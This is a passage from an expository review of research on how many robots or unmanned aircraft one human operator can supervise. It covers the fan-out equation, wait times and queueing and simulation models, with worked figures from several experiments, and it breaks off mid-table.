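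The first method is to find the *fan-out plateau*. As a team grows, it finishes its task faster or covers more ground, until the operator has no attention left. Extra vehicles then add nothing, and they can make the results worse if they still demand attention. The plateau directly shows how much another vehicle helps, but finding it takes a long time. To locate a plateau somewhere between 4 and 12 robots, Olsen and Wood estimated that they would need to test eight team sizes, with many runs at each. With ten people and 20 minutes a run, that would take almost 27 hours for one kind of robot and one screen.

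The second method needs far fewer runs. At regular intervals, a computer counts the vehicles that are making progress, and the average count is the measured fan-out. The surplus vehicles take some attention, so this is an estimate, but Olsen and Wood did not expect the error to affect comparisons between designs.

The plateau corresponds to the NT/IT + 1 form of the equation and the active count to the AT/IT form, so the two methods' results can differ by up to one vehicle even under ideal conditions.

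Both methods also need a task with enough work in it. Olsen and Wood saw task saturation in their first tests, which started every robot in the same corner of a maze. People concentrated on the robots in front and left those behind idle, even after the lead robots had opened up more space. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved this. Showing the whole maze from the start also caused early saturation, because driving to a known target takes less work than searching for one. The later tests therefore hid every area that no robot had visited.

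The number of active robots rose slowly at the start of a run and fell towards the end, as fewer targets remained. An average over the whole run therefore understates how many robots the operator could keep active in the middle.

### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood first tested paid students one at a time on the maze searches. Some made little effort, and the videotapes showed that they could easily have managed more robots. The researchers then turned the tests into races, with eight people at identical workstations and cash prizes for the first three. Fan-out became much higher and more uniform, so a measured fan-out partly reflects how hard people are trying.

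Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to touch ten targets as quickly as possible. They directed each robot by dragging a marker to its destination. The races used three kinds of robot with the same controls. The *simple* robot drove straight towards its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. The *bounce* robot bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. The *planning* robot detected all obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a path around them.

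In the first competition, eight people ran eight races each in mazes with an obstacle density of 35%. The second competition repeated this with a density of 22%. Olsen and Wood reported the times without a unit.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Activity time | Measured fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
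| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out rose with the robot's ability and fell with the difficulty of the maze. The easier maze raised fan-out by 78% for the planning robot, compared with 26% for the simple robot and 14% for the bounce robot.

### What the races tested

Olsen and Wood did not time the interactions. They calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by the measured fan-out, so dividing activity time by interaction effort returns the same measured fan-out. These results therefore cannot confirm the equation by comparing predicted and measured fan-out. They could, however, test whether interaction effort stayed the same when the robots changed and the controls did not. In each of the first two competitions, Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in interaction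 effort between the three robots.

Interaction effort calculated this way equals the average time between commands. Suppose a person issues 100 commands in 300 seconds, and each command keeps a robot going for 12 seconds. The commands produce 1,200 seconds of activity, so an average of four robots are active. Interaction effort is 12/4, or 3 seconds, and the person issues a command every 3 seconds on average. The two are equal even if the person does nothing between commands. The races therefore showed that people gave commands about equally often whichever robot they had, and that better robots did more with each command.

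Predicting the second competition from the first is a harder test. If interaction effort had stayed at its earlier values, the activity times in the easier maze would have given fan-outs of 1.63 for the simple robot, 4.10 for the bounce robot and 8.40 for the planning robot. The measured values were 1.84, 3.36 and 9.09, so the predictions were 11% too low, 22% too high and 8% too low, respectively. The predicted order of the three robots was correct.

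With only eight people, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that interaction effort was constant. In the easier maze, it was 26% higher for the bounce robot than for the planning robot. A third competition used a much smaller display, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze. This raised interaction effort by 25% for the bounce robot, 26% for the planning robot and 46% for the simple robot. As Olsen and Wood had hoped, the measure rose with the worse screen for every robot. But for two of the robots, the rise was no larger than the gap between them in the easier maze, so if two designs use different robots, a 25% difference in interaction effort might come from the robots alone.

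On the small display, interaction effort was no longer the same for all three robots. It was 4.48 for the simple robot, 3.47 for the bounce robot and 3.63 for the planning robot. Fan-out for the simple robot had dropped to 1.12, so people were mostly steering one robot and spent their time entering commands, with little planning.

A fourth competition varied the speed of the robots. A person can leave a slower robot alone for longer, even when its abilities and controls are the same. At the highest speed, fan-out for simple robots was 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one moving all the time. Interaction effort rose from about 3.1 at the lower speeds to 3.67.

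The bounce robot changed more steadily. Its fan-out rose from 1.62 at the highest speed to 4.44 at the lowest, and its interaction effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attributed the rise in interaction effort to the extra monitoring and context switching needed when more robots are active. Someone who had tested only the fastest robots and assumed constant interaction effort would have predicted a fan-out of 5.35 for the slowest, about a fifth too high.

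Interaction effort for the planning robot was lowest when nine were active, which seems to contradict this explanation. But a robot that finds its own way around obstacles leaves its user with fewer problems to solve. The roughly constant effort in the first two competitions may therefore be partly a coincidence, with extra monitoring cancelling out easier problem solving.

### Predicting a team from single robots

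Crandall and colleagues made their predictions before they tested any teams, and used different people for the two steps. A first group of 13 people provided the neglect-impact and interface-efficiency curves for two control schemes, point-to-point and region of interest. In the region-of-interest scheme, the robot planned its own path and explored by itself. The mazes had three levels of difficulty, depending on the number of dead ends.

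The researchers used these curves to predict how long a person would take to collect nine goals with each of the four possible three-robot teams, from three point-to-point robots to three region-of-interest robots. A second group of 24 people then did the task, giving between 9 and 15 results for each combination of team and maze.

In the easiest mazes, the predicted and measured times were close, although the results were not statistically significant. In the harder mazes, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted.

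This happened because busy operators used what Crandall and colleagues call a "zone defense", spreading the robots over the maze and waiting for a goal to appear near one of them. The prediction assumed that every robot needed regular attention to be useful, but a robot parked in the right place avoided a long drive later. Counting only active robots would also have missed this contribution, because a parked robot does not move.

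For the teams it got wrong, the model had calculated that a person would do as well with two robots as with three. It correctly predicted that the operator would be overloaded, but it could not predict how people would cope. Since every team had three robots, the experiment did not test whether the model could find the best team size.

### Predicting the best team size

Crandall and Cummings tested that directly by having twelve people supervise teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying a target on video. Each person completed six sessions.

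Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The average rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three objects more than teams of two collected. These counts understate how much the larger teams did, because they also fetched objects from deeper in the maze. But teams of six and eight left significantly more robots behind when time ran out than teams of two and four did. From these results, the researchers put the measured fan-out between four and six.

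*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) gives the average times the predictions are based on. The last column applies the basic equation, NT/IT + 1, to these times.

| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 3.2 |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 3.8 |
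| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 4.3 |

(The researchers report a prediction of 2.45 for the team of two, but their own times give 2.22.)

Predicted fan-out ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 with the same people, robots and screen, nearly all because neglect time changed. Operators with two robots often interrupted them, while those with eight let them run and sent them to more distant goals. A designer who tested with two robots would conclude that one person could supervise two, half the smallest team in the measured range.

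Counting active robots had a similar problem, since a team of two can never have more than two active. With eight robots, each spent about half its time waiting for the operator, so about four were working at any moment. This count agrees with the lower end of the measured range, but only because eight robots were more than the operators could keep busy.

Crandall and Cummings also tried two more elaborate prediction methods. The first added wait time to the equation and gave similar predictions for all team sizes, but they were too low. The second, which Crandall and colleagues had used for teams of three, predicted a fan-out of three from data on teams of two, four and eight, and a fan-out of five from data on teams of six.

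They then built a simulation that used the full range of recorded behaviour instead of averages, including how robots performed with and without attention, which robot the operator chose next and how long the choice took. The simulated teams followed the measured trends in objects collected and robots lost, but did slightly worse than the real teams. The predictions became less accurate the more the simulated team size differed from the observed one, especially when the data came from teams of two. A simulation with fixed operator behaviour cannot reproduce how people change their strategy when they have more robots. The researchers also estimated that operators chose the right robot less often as the team grew.

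### What the robot can do and what the operator believes

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins and colleagues attribute much of the error in such predictions to neglect time. Their model distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator believes it can. The first sets the upper limit, or *potential fan-out*, and the second affects the *actual fan-out*. In their first experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people kept working, and the new model came closer.

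*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulated escape rooms in which a player sends robots to find keys and carry them to locks. In the simpler version, the player deals with one robot at a time and estimates how long it will work alone. Afterwards, the player can see only the robot's projected path and a countdown based on the estimate. The robots travel in straight lines at a set speed, so the computer can calculate how long each one can actually work alone. Every second, it also records how many robots are active.

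The second version adds walls, moving traffic and lists of tasks for each robot. If a player interrupts a robot early, the computer adds the time the robot had already worked to the time it would have needed to finish its projected path. This corrects for the early interventions that misled Olsen and Wood when they measured neglect time without a user. The result is an estimate because traffic can force a detour, and it may need calibration.

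This design separates the operator's attention from the robot's ability more cleanly than earlier experiments did. It may also make beliefs matter more than they would in practice, because a player who cannot see the robots has to rely on the countdown. An operator with a live map could notice a stopped vehicle before the estimated time was up. The simulation also treats any activity as adequate performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key still counts towards the measured fan-out.

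A follow-up experiment, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), used a new test in which the surroundings and robots were less predictable. The new model was again more accurate than the two older ones. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, its predictions also stayed below a fixed limit, while those of the older models were unbounded.

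The basic equation can predict too many vehicles if neglect time includes time when a vehicle is stopped. Suppose a vehicle stops after 90 seconds without attention, but the operator stays away for 180. If a researcher enters all 180 seconds as neglect time, with an interaction time of 30 seconds, the equation gives seven vehicles. The operator could keep at most four of them working, however long the absences were.

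Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, draws on three experiments and concludes that greater autonomy alone does not increase the number of robots a person can supervise. The operator's attention also has to match what the robots can do. If a vehicle can run alone for 180 seconds instead of 90, but its operator still returns after 90, the operator can supervise no more vehicles than before. In that case, training the operator or showing how much longer the vehicle can run alone might increase fan-out more than improving the vehicle further.

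The model also requires more information than the basic equation. A designer can calculate how long a planned vehicle should run alone, but has to test people to find out how long they will believe it can run alone.

### Why predictions err in both directions

Perkins and colleagues found that the older models predicted too many robots, while Crandall and Cummings found that the basic equation predicted too few. The two results are compatible because they measured fan-out differently. Perkins and colleagues counted active robots, while Crandall and Cummings looked for the team size that gave the best results, which can include several waiting robots. Crandall and Cummings also took neglect times from operators who often stepped in early, which lowered the prediction.

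The basic equation is most likely to overestimate fan-out when neglect time is measured on a vehicle running by itself and interaction time is measured on a person with only one or two vehicles. The first measurement leaves out early interventions and late returns, and the second leaves out much of the work of monitoring a large team. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) identifies ideal conditions of this kind as an assumption of the fan-out metric. Designers often have no other data before they build a full team.

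The equation is more likely to underestimate the best team size when the neglect time comes from an operator with time to spare, when one vehicle can do another's job, or when waiting does little harm.

Predicted rankings have been more accurate than predicted values. In Olsen and Wood's first two competitions, the robot with the longest activity time had the highest fan-out and the one with the shortest had the lowest. Crandall and colleagues ranked their teams almost correctly even where they misjudged the completion times. But a fair ranking requires testing each design under the same conditions. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, one design scored 2.2 in a team of two and 4.3 in a team of eight, so a worse design could easily have appeared better if it had been tested in the larger team.

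### Tasks without a plateau

The equation assumes that each vehicle needs its own share of the operator's time. An operator who can direct many vehicles at once may never reach a plateau. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an online study in which people controlled large swarms of simple robots, found signs that some tasks have no plateau.

These robots had no autonomy, so their neglect time was close to zero and the basic equation would give a fan-out of about one. People could still control a large swarm, which is possible only if they do not have to steer each robot separately. The study contrasts this result with a plateau of about eight robots that it attributes to Olsen and Wood. But Olsen and Wood counted active robots in their races, and their figures ranged from 0.89 to 9.09 depending on the robot, its speed, the maze and the screen, so eight is not a general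 limit.

Group commands can also help with more capable vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for controlling swarms, notes that sending one command to several robots reduces the interaction time per robot and raises fan-out.

Perkins extended the fan-out model to group commands and tested it in one of the dissertation's experiments. The dissertation reports that the extended model accurately predicted performance whether people directed robots individually or in groups. Large teams needed group commands to perform well, but operators using them were less able to see what an individual robot was doing or to redirect it.

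## Wait time

The basic fan-out equation leaves out the time a vehicle waits when its operator is busy with another or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait time to the equation and used data from simulated air strikes to calculate how much it lowers the predicted number of vehicles.

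### Three kinds of delay

A vehicle loses time whenever its performance is below the threshold. Cummings and Mitchell divide this time into three parts, according to what the operator is doing.

*Interaction wait time* is the time a vehicle waits while the operator is working on it but has not yet given it a useful command. A robot steered by joystick waits briefly many times in a row. An aircraft that needs a new mission waits much longer, because the operator has to devise one.

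*Queue wait time* is the time a vehicle waits while the operator deals with another vehicle. If two planetary rovers get stuck at the same time and freeing the first takes two minutes, the second spends those two minutes in the queue.

*Situation awareness wait time* is the time a vehicle waits because the operator does not know it needs help. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It can suffer when people have too much to do, or so little that they become bored. Slow faults are harder to notice than sudden ones. An engine failure is obvious, but a drifting navigation system may take an aircraft well off course before anyone looks. The delay can last from seconds to minutes.

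Delays can be dangerous even with a single vehicle. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, cite a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia. Ice had formed on the aircraft, and they argue that the extra work for the crew made the aircraft wait too long. They believe automatic flight control would have prevented the accident.

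### The revised equation

Cummings and Mitchell add the wait time, WT, to the interaction time:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Here WT is the sum of the queue and situation awareness wait times. It leaves out interaction wait time, which is already part of IT.

A vehicle with 90 seconds of neglect time and 30 seconds of interaction time has a predicted fan-out of 90/30 + 1, or 4. A 30-second wait lowers this to 90/(30 + 30) + 1, or 2.5, so the operator can supervise only two vehicles.

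Cummings and Mitchell reason that the wait in effect lengthens the interaction, because the operator should have been attending to the vehicle during that time. This makes sense if the operator loses the time, for instance by watching the wrong screen, but less sense for a queue, where the operator spends the time on another vehicle and the equation has already counted it as interaction time.

If an operator attends to five such vehicles in turn and notices every need at once, a round takes 150 seconds. Each vehicle runs for 90 seconds, waits for 30 and gets attention for 30, so the revised equation gives 2.5 vehicles. With six vehicles, the wait is 60 seconds and the equation gives two. With four, there is no wait and the equation gives four. The prediction for the same operator and the same kind of vehicle therefore depends on the size of the team used to measure the wait. The operator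 can manage more than 2.5 vehicles, because removing one of the five would end the waiting.

Unnoticed delays, by contrast, can occur even in a small team, because an operator can overlook a stopped vehicle. How much the correction should lower the estimate therefore depends largely on which kind of delay is more common.

### An experiment with four strike aircraft

The researchers had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft attacking targets among enemy air defences. Nine were serving officers or in officer training, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated military drones. They trained for 90 minutes to two hours.

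The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to arm and fire the weapons within set time windows, keep the aircraft out of threatened areas and change the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new target, a new threat or a system failure. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 such events and one with 13. In the busier session, two or three events could occur within a minute. The simulation ran at about four times real speed.

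Three people used each of four versions of the software:

- The *text version* listed each aircraft's schedule in a table.
- The *timeline version* showed the same schedules as coloured bars.
- The *recommending version* added warnings of periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggested changes to the schedule.
- The *veto version* had the timeline without the recommendations, and armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

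Unnoticed delays made up most of the waiting in both sessions.

| Kind of delay | Mean | Share of waiting, 7 events | Share of waiting, 13 events | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
| Not noticed | 263.7 s | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |

The means appear to be totals for a half-hour session rather than the lengths of single delays. The 263.7 seconds are 69% of the sum of the three means, which fits the shares in the two sessions. The totals varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 239.7 seconds for unnoticed delays.

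The share of queueing differed significantly between the two sessions, but the share of unnoticed delay did not. The last column shows that people whose aircraft waited unnoticed for longer had much lower mission scores. Part of this correlation arises because a missed target both lowered the score and added a fixed 30 seconds to the waiting time.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into their equation, the fall in predicted capacity ranged from 36% with the veto version of the software to 67% with the recommending version. The 30-second wait in the example above lowers fan-out by 37.5%. A fall of 67% would reduce a predicted capacity of four vehicles to 1.3.

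These percentages compare one calculation with another. Adding any wait to the equation lowers its result, so the drop alone does not show that the lower figure is right. Every participant in the experiment had four aircraft, so it did not test whether the mission would go better with three or five. One observation does support Cummings and Mitchell. People using the recommending version visibly struggled with four aircraft, and only the revised equation reflected this.

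### Why the recommendations did harm

Cummings and Mitchell expected the recommending version to keep unnoticed delays low because its users would stay involved in the decisions. In the busier session, however, it produced significantly more unnoticed delay than the veto version and the lowest scores of the four versions. In the quieter session, the four versions' scores did not differ significantly.

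The trouble came from a button that operators used to ask commanders to postpone an attack. The chance of approval for a request made t seconds before the deadline was 1 − e^(−t/450), which is about 12% one minute ahead, 49% five minutes ahead and 86% fifteen minutes ahead. Operators did not know the formula, but they had learned in training that early requests were more likely to succeed. Each answer took five seconds, and operators could not make another request until it arrived. Postponing one attack also usually changed when the aircraft would reach its later targets.

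The software highlighted clashes up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested attacks to postpone. Each suggestion solved one clash but could create another. Mitchell and colleagues saw operators try to perfect the schedule of all four aircraft instead of dealing with the next few minutes. Some kept asking for the same postponement until the last moment, when they had almost no chance of getting it. Cummings and Mitchell reported in an earlier paper on the experiment that operators under pressure also treated clashes 10 to 15 minutes away as if they were as certain as those in the next five, although many of the distant ones would never happen.

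While operators worked on the timeline, they paid little attention to the map. Aircraft flew into threatened areas, or circled over the wrong target while the operator tried to fire at the right one. Long queues formed late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan arrived together.

People with the text version could not easily see distant clashes, so they asked for a postponement only when they were about to miss a deadline. Their scores were about average. The comparison, in which only three people used the aid, suggests that a warning can take up more attention than it saves. It does not show which part of the aid caused the problem, because the highlighting and the suggestions always appeared together.

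### Why the veto did not remove the delay

In the other versions, an operator who forgot to arm or fire left an aircraft circling over its target, which was a common cause of unnoticed delay. In the veto version, the computer armed and fired on time, and total wait time was the lowest of the four versions.

The computer could fire only if the aircraft was at the right target at the right time, and the operator still had to get it there. When a new threat appeared on the route or a commander added a target, the aircraft followed the old plan until the operator noticed and changed it. These remaining delays lowered predicted capacity by 36%.

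The operators also took about as long to answer questions from their simulated commanders as people with the text version did, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that following the mission takes more mental effort when the computer carries out the attacks.

Lower wait time did not mean fewer serious mistakes, either. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target during a session, and the operators then had to prevent any attack on it. They destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. More of these errors occurred with the text and veto versions than with the other two, but there were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. An attack on a cancelled target added only the time the aircraft spent on it to the wait time. An operator who lets the computer fire without checking can therefore have a short wait time and a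 high predicted capacity.

### What counted as not noticing

The researchers could not observe whether an operator had noticed a problem, so they inferred it from mouse clicks, screenshots and their own notes. Cummings and Mitchell describe a delay from loss of situation awareness as one in which an aircraft had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. In Mitchell and colleagues' fuller account, the category also included any other delay that did not count as interaction or queueing. A delay counted as interaction if the operator was working on the aircraft, and as queueing if the operator was busy with another aircraft and then moved quickly to this one.

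An operator could therefore count as not having noticed a problem while still thinking about it or after deciding to leave it for later. Some operators did put problems off. In one session, an overloaded operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and neglected the others. The shares of 63% and 72% may include some deliberate neglect.

The data also could not show how long operators needed to reorient themselves after switching to another aircraft. The software recorded when they selected an aircraft but not when they understood its situation, so the reorientation time remained part of interaction wait time.

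Because unnoticed delay made up a large share of the total, Mitchell and colleagues argue that there must be a limit to the number of vehicles anyone can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. More automation shortens interactions and queues, they say, but does not necessarily make people notice problems sooner. The experiment gives this argument only modest support, because it varied the software that helped the operator but not the aircraft's ability to fly and navigate. Unnoticed delay also differed between versions in the busier session, so better displays or alarms might reduce it further. Mitchell and colleagues accept that training and a better interface would help, but expect unnoticed delay to remain the largest part of the total.

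Cummings and Mitchell offer the equation as an upper limit that allows for human delays, not as an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. Even as a limit, it can be too low, as it was in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment. One likely reason is that it counts the operator's time on other vehicles twice. An average over a whole session also hides the moments when the operator falls behind. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted the work on fan-out into a dynamic model to predict workload during supervision.

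### The best number and the largest number

Two overloaded operators in the strike experiment each had four aircraft. One concentrated on two at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to look after all four at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two operators are too few to prove much, but the case shows why operators sometimes get better results with fewer aircraft than the most they can be given.

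Wait time alone is not enough to determine the best number of vehicles, because equal waits can do very different amounts of harm. In the experiment's original plan, each aircraft reached its target area 30 seconds before it had to arm. A 20-second delay on the way would do no harm, but a 40-second delay could make it miss its target. Mitchell and colleagues therefore called for a measure of how much waiting harms the mission.

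*Predicting Operator Capacity for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and colleagues, 2007) takes this approach with a model that relates the operator's performance to the mission's costs and complexity. The best team has the lowest total cost, which includes items such as fuel and missed targets.

Suppose an operator can serve up to four aircraft without making any of them wait. Adding aircraft up to that number lets the team reach more targets in time. With a fifth, aircraft have to wait for the operator, and the team begins to miss targets again.

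| Aircraft | Fuel cost | Missed targets | Total cost if each miss costs 8 | Total cost if each miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 44 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 38 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 66 | 90 |

If each target is worth 8 units, three aircraft are best. The operator has time for a fourth, but it would burn 10 units of fuel to save one more target. If each target is worth 20 units, four aircraft are best, even though the operator's capacity is the same.

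*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* estimates that one operator can supervise five combat aircraft on missions against air defences, after allowing for workload and the demands of the operation. The strike experiment could not confirm this figure because nobody in it supervised more than four, but it did show that the pace of the mission also matters. With 7 unexpected events, operators coped well with four aircraft whichever software they had, but with 13 their performance generally dropped.

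## The operator as a server in a queue

The fan-out equation gives four vehicles when each runs for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, but it assumes that requests for help are evenly spaced. When they are not, some vehicles must wait while the operator helps others, even though the operator is idle at other times. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to calculate how long they wait.

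In queueing terms, the operator is a *server*. The *arrival rate* is the number of requests for help per minute. The *service time* is how long the operator takes to handle a request, which here is the interaction time. The *queue discipline* is the rule for choosing the next request, such as first come, first served.

### One mechanic and several machines

Each vehicle in a team runs, requests help, waits its turn, gets the operator's attention and runs again. A waiting vehicle cannot make another request, so in a small, closed team new requests become rarer as the queue grows. A queue at a bank counter, by contrast, hardly affects how many more customers arrive, because the bank has thousands of them. Textbooks call the closed case the *machine-repair* or *finite-source* queue and describe it with one mechanic who looks after N machines.

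If no vehicle ever had to wait, each would complete this cycle in NT + IT seconds, and N vehicles would make N/(NT + IT) requests per second. The operator can answer at most 1/IT requests per second. The two rates are equal when

N = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

This is the fan-out equation, which in queueing theory gives the *saturation point*, the team size at which perfectly spaced requests would keep the operator busy all the time. The main limit on how much work gets done is the vehicles' running times in smaller teams and the operator's time in larger ones.

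Calculating the waits requires an assumption about how the times vary. The simplest is that both follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are occasional. If interactions average 30 seconds, 63% of them are shorter than that and 14% last more than a minute. An interaction already under way will last another 30 seconds on average, however long it has lasted so far.

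With exponential times, the average wait can be calculated one team size at a time. When a vehicle needs attention, the average number of vehicles already at the operator, either waiting or receiving attention, equals the average number there at a random moment in a team with one vehicle fewer. A single vehicle never waits and receives attention for 30 seconds of every 120, so the average number at the operator is 0.25. In a team of two, a vehicle therefore waits an average of 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 seconds. This lengthens its cycle to 127.5 seconds, of which it spends 37.5 at the operator, so the average number there is 2 × 37.5 / 127.5, or 0.59. In a team of three, the average wait is 0.59 × 30, or about 18 seconds.

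| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait per request | Running unattended | Running unattended if times never vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 7.5 s | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 65% | 18 s | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 79% | 31 s | 2.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 89% | 49 s | 2.7 | 3 |
| 6 | 95% | 70 s | 2.8 | 3 |
| 8 | 99% | 122 s | 3.0 | 3 |

With four vehicles, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet requests wait about half a minute on average. An average of only 2.4 vehicles run unattended, compared with three in the fan-out equation. A fifth vehicle raises that average by about 0.3, and a sixth raises it by less than 0.2. Because the gains shrink gradually, the fan-out plateau that researchers look for in experiments has no clear starting point.

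Exponential times probably vary more than real ones, which would make these estimated waits too long. If the times never varied, none of the four vehicles would have to wait. But the model also assumes that the operator notices every request immediately and that vehicles need help independently of each other. A gust of wind that stops three aircraft together would create a longer queue than the model predicts.

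Robots sometimes have to wait even when the operator has plenty of free time. The learning robot in *Reverse to Advance* has a predicted fan-out of 33 in the test-tube task. If one operator supervised ten such robots, with exponentially distributed times and an average of 42 seconds per intervention, the operator would be busy 30% of the time and a robot would wait 14.5 seconds per request on average.

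### Simulating a mission event by event

The machine-repair formula covers identical vehicles that make one kind of request. A *discrete-event simulation* can handle vehicles that differ from one another, several kinds of request and any distribution of times. The program keeps a list of upcoming events and moves its clock straight from one event to the next.

Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built such a simulation for one operator and a mixed team. It works as follows:

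1. *List the events.* A vehicle may reach its destination and need someone to examine its camera picture. The operator may decide to change a route that would have worked anyway. Or the surroundings may create work, for example when a new threat appears on a vehicle's path.
2. *Draw the time until each event from a distribution.* New threats appear on their own schedule, even if the operator has not dealt with the last one. But a vehicle cannot send a second picture until the operator has examined the first. Nehme represents the time in between as a visit to an "imaginary server", which gives the same closed loop as the machine-repair queue, with a separate neglect time for each kind of event.
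3. *Add a delay before the operator notices.* In Nehme's model, this delay is longest when the operator has been very busy or nearly idle.
4. *Choose the next event from the queue.* The simulated operator may take events in order of arrival, or take the most important one first without interrupting the current task.
5. *Draw a service time.* This includes the time needed to switch to the vehicle and decide what to do.
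6. *Update the vehicles.* A shorter route, for example, brings forward a vehicle's next request.

The program repeats these steps until the mission ends, then runs the mission thousands of times and averages the results.

### Comparing the simulation with people

In Nehme's online test, 74 people each supervised five vehicles for ten minutes. They sent the vehicles to areas of interest, steered them around threats, and searched camera images for objects such as cars and swimming pools. One group had five identical aircraft. Another had three of these aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles. The third had two of the original aircraft, two underwater vehicles, and a high-altitude aircraft that needed only a click at each destination.

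When Nehme ran the simulation with the distributions measured in each group, its average scores, waits and busy times all fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the measured averages. This checked that the parts of the model fitted together, but it did not test prediction, because the inputs came from the same people whose results the simulation reproduced.

To test the simulation's predictions, Nehme used data from the group with three aircraft and two underwater vehicles to forecast the other two groups' results. The forecasts for the group with five identical aircraft were within the confidence intervals. For the group with the most varied team, the simulation overestimated the score and underestimated how much of the time operators were busy. It used a picture search time of 24.4 seconds, taken from the group that supplied the data, but operators with the varied team took 27.6 seconds.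 Nehme suggests that they felt free to take longer because they had less to do.

The predicted wait for the varied team was accurate only because two errors cancelled out. The searches in the simulation were too short, which reduced the wait, but the simulated operator put route changes ahead of searches more often than real operators did, which increased it. A designer who checked only the waiting time would have thought the model was right.

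Nehme also found that errors in the inputs affected waiting time more than any other output, and that errors in service times had a larger effect than errors in the times between requests. The same is true of the machine-repair queue. With four vehicles, an interaction time 20% longer than expected raises the average wait from 31 to 43 seconds, while a neglect time 20% shorter than expected raises it to only 37 seconds.

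Waiting times varied less in the simulation than in the experiment, partly because every simulated operator used the same rule to choose the next task. The simulation could therefore get the average wait right and still underestimate the wait for vehicles supervised by the slowest operators.

Nehme then applied the model to earlier maze missions with two, four, six and eight robots. Without the delay for unnoticed events, it overestimated the scores of the three larger teams. The model matched the scores best when the delay was zero while the operator was busy 30% to 70% of the time and rose steeply outside that range. But Nehme had chosen the size of the delay to minimize errors on these same missions, so some improvement was to be expected.

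Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, provide stronger evidence. In an experiment with 74 participants, apparently the one already mentioned, they found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were very busy. Including the measured relation in the simulation made it better at reproducing the data and at predicting the results of other vehicle teams.

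### Predicting a change in design

A simulation is most useful to a designer if it can predict how well people will perform with equipment that does not exist yet. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) tested for this ability with 64 people, using the same maze task and team sizes as Crandall and Cummings's earlier experiment.

The participants formed four groups of 16. The basic group searched the map without help for the city each pickup required, and assigned the robots all their destinations. The second group had software that suggested two cities and was right 70–75% of the time. In the third, a robot idle for 15 seconds chose its own destination unless the operator overruled it. The fourth group had both aids.

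The researchers built their simulation only from the basic group's recordings. It replays short stretches of recorded behaviour instead of drawing times from fitted curves. The program first draws the time the operator takes to choose a robot, and then the choice. For the chosen robot, it replays a recording of a robot in a similar situation receiving attention, followed by one of a robot left alone, while the other robots continue with their own recordings. To find similar situations, the program sorts the robots into 22 states, such as exploring an unknown path or waiting for help with an object, and favours recordings from about the same point in the mission.

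The researchers predicted the effect of the city suggestions by shortening the map searches in the recordings by an average of about five seconds, a figure from a separate test. They predicted the effect of the self-directed robots by cutting each long idle period to 15 seconds and adding a recording of a robot setting off for a new goal. They also scaled the predictions to correct for the simulation's errors in reproducing the basic group.

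| Design | Predicted rise in score, 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots | How the predictions compared with people's results |
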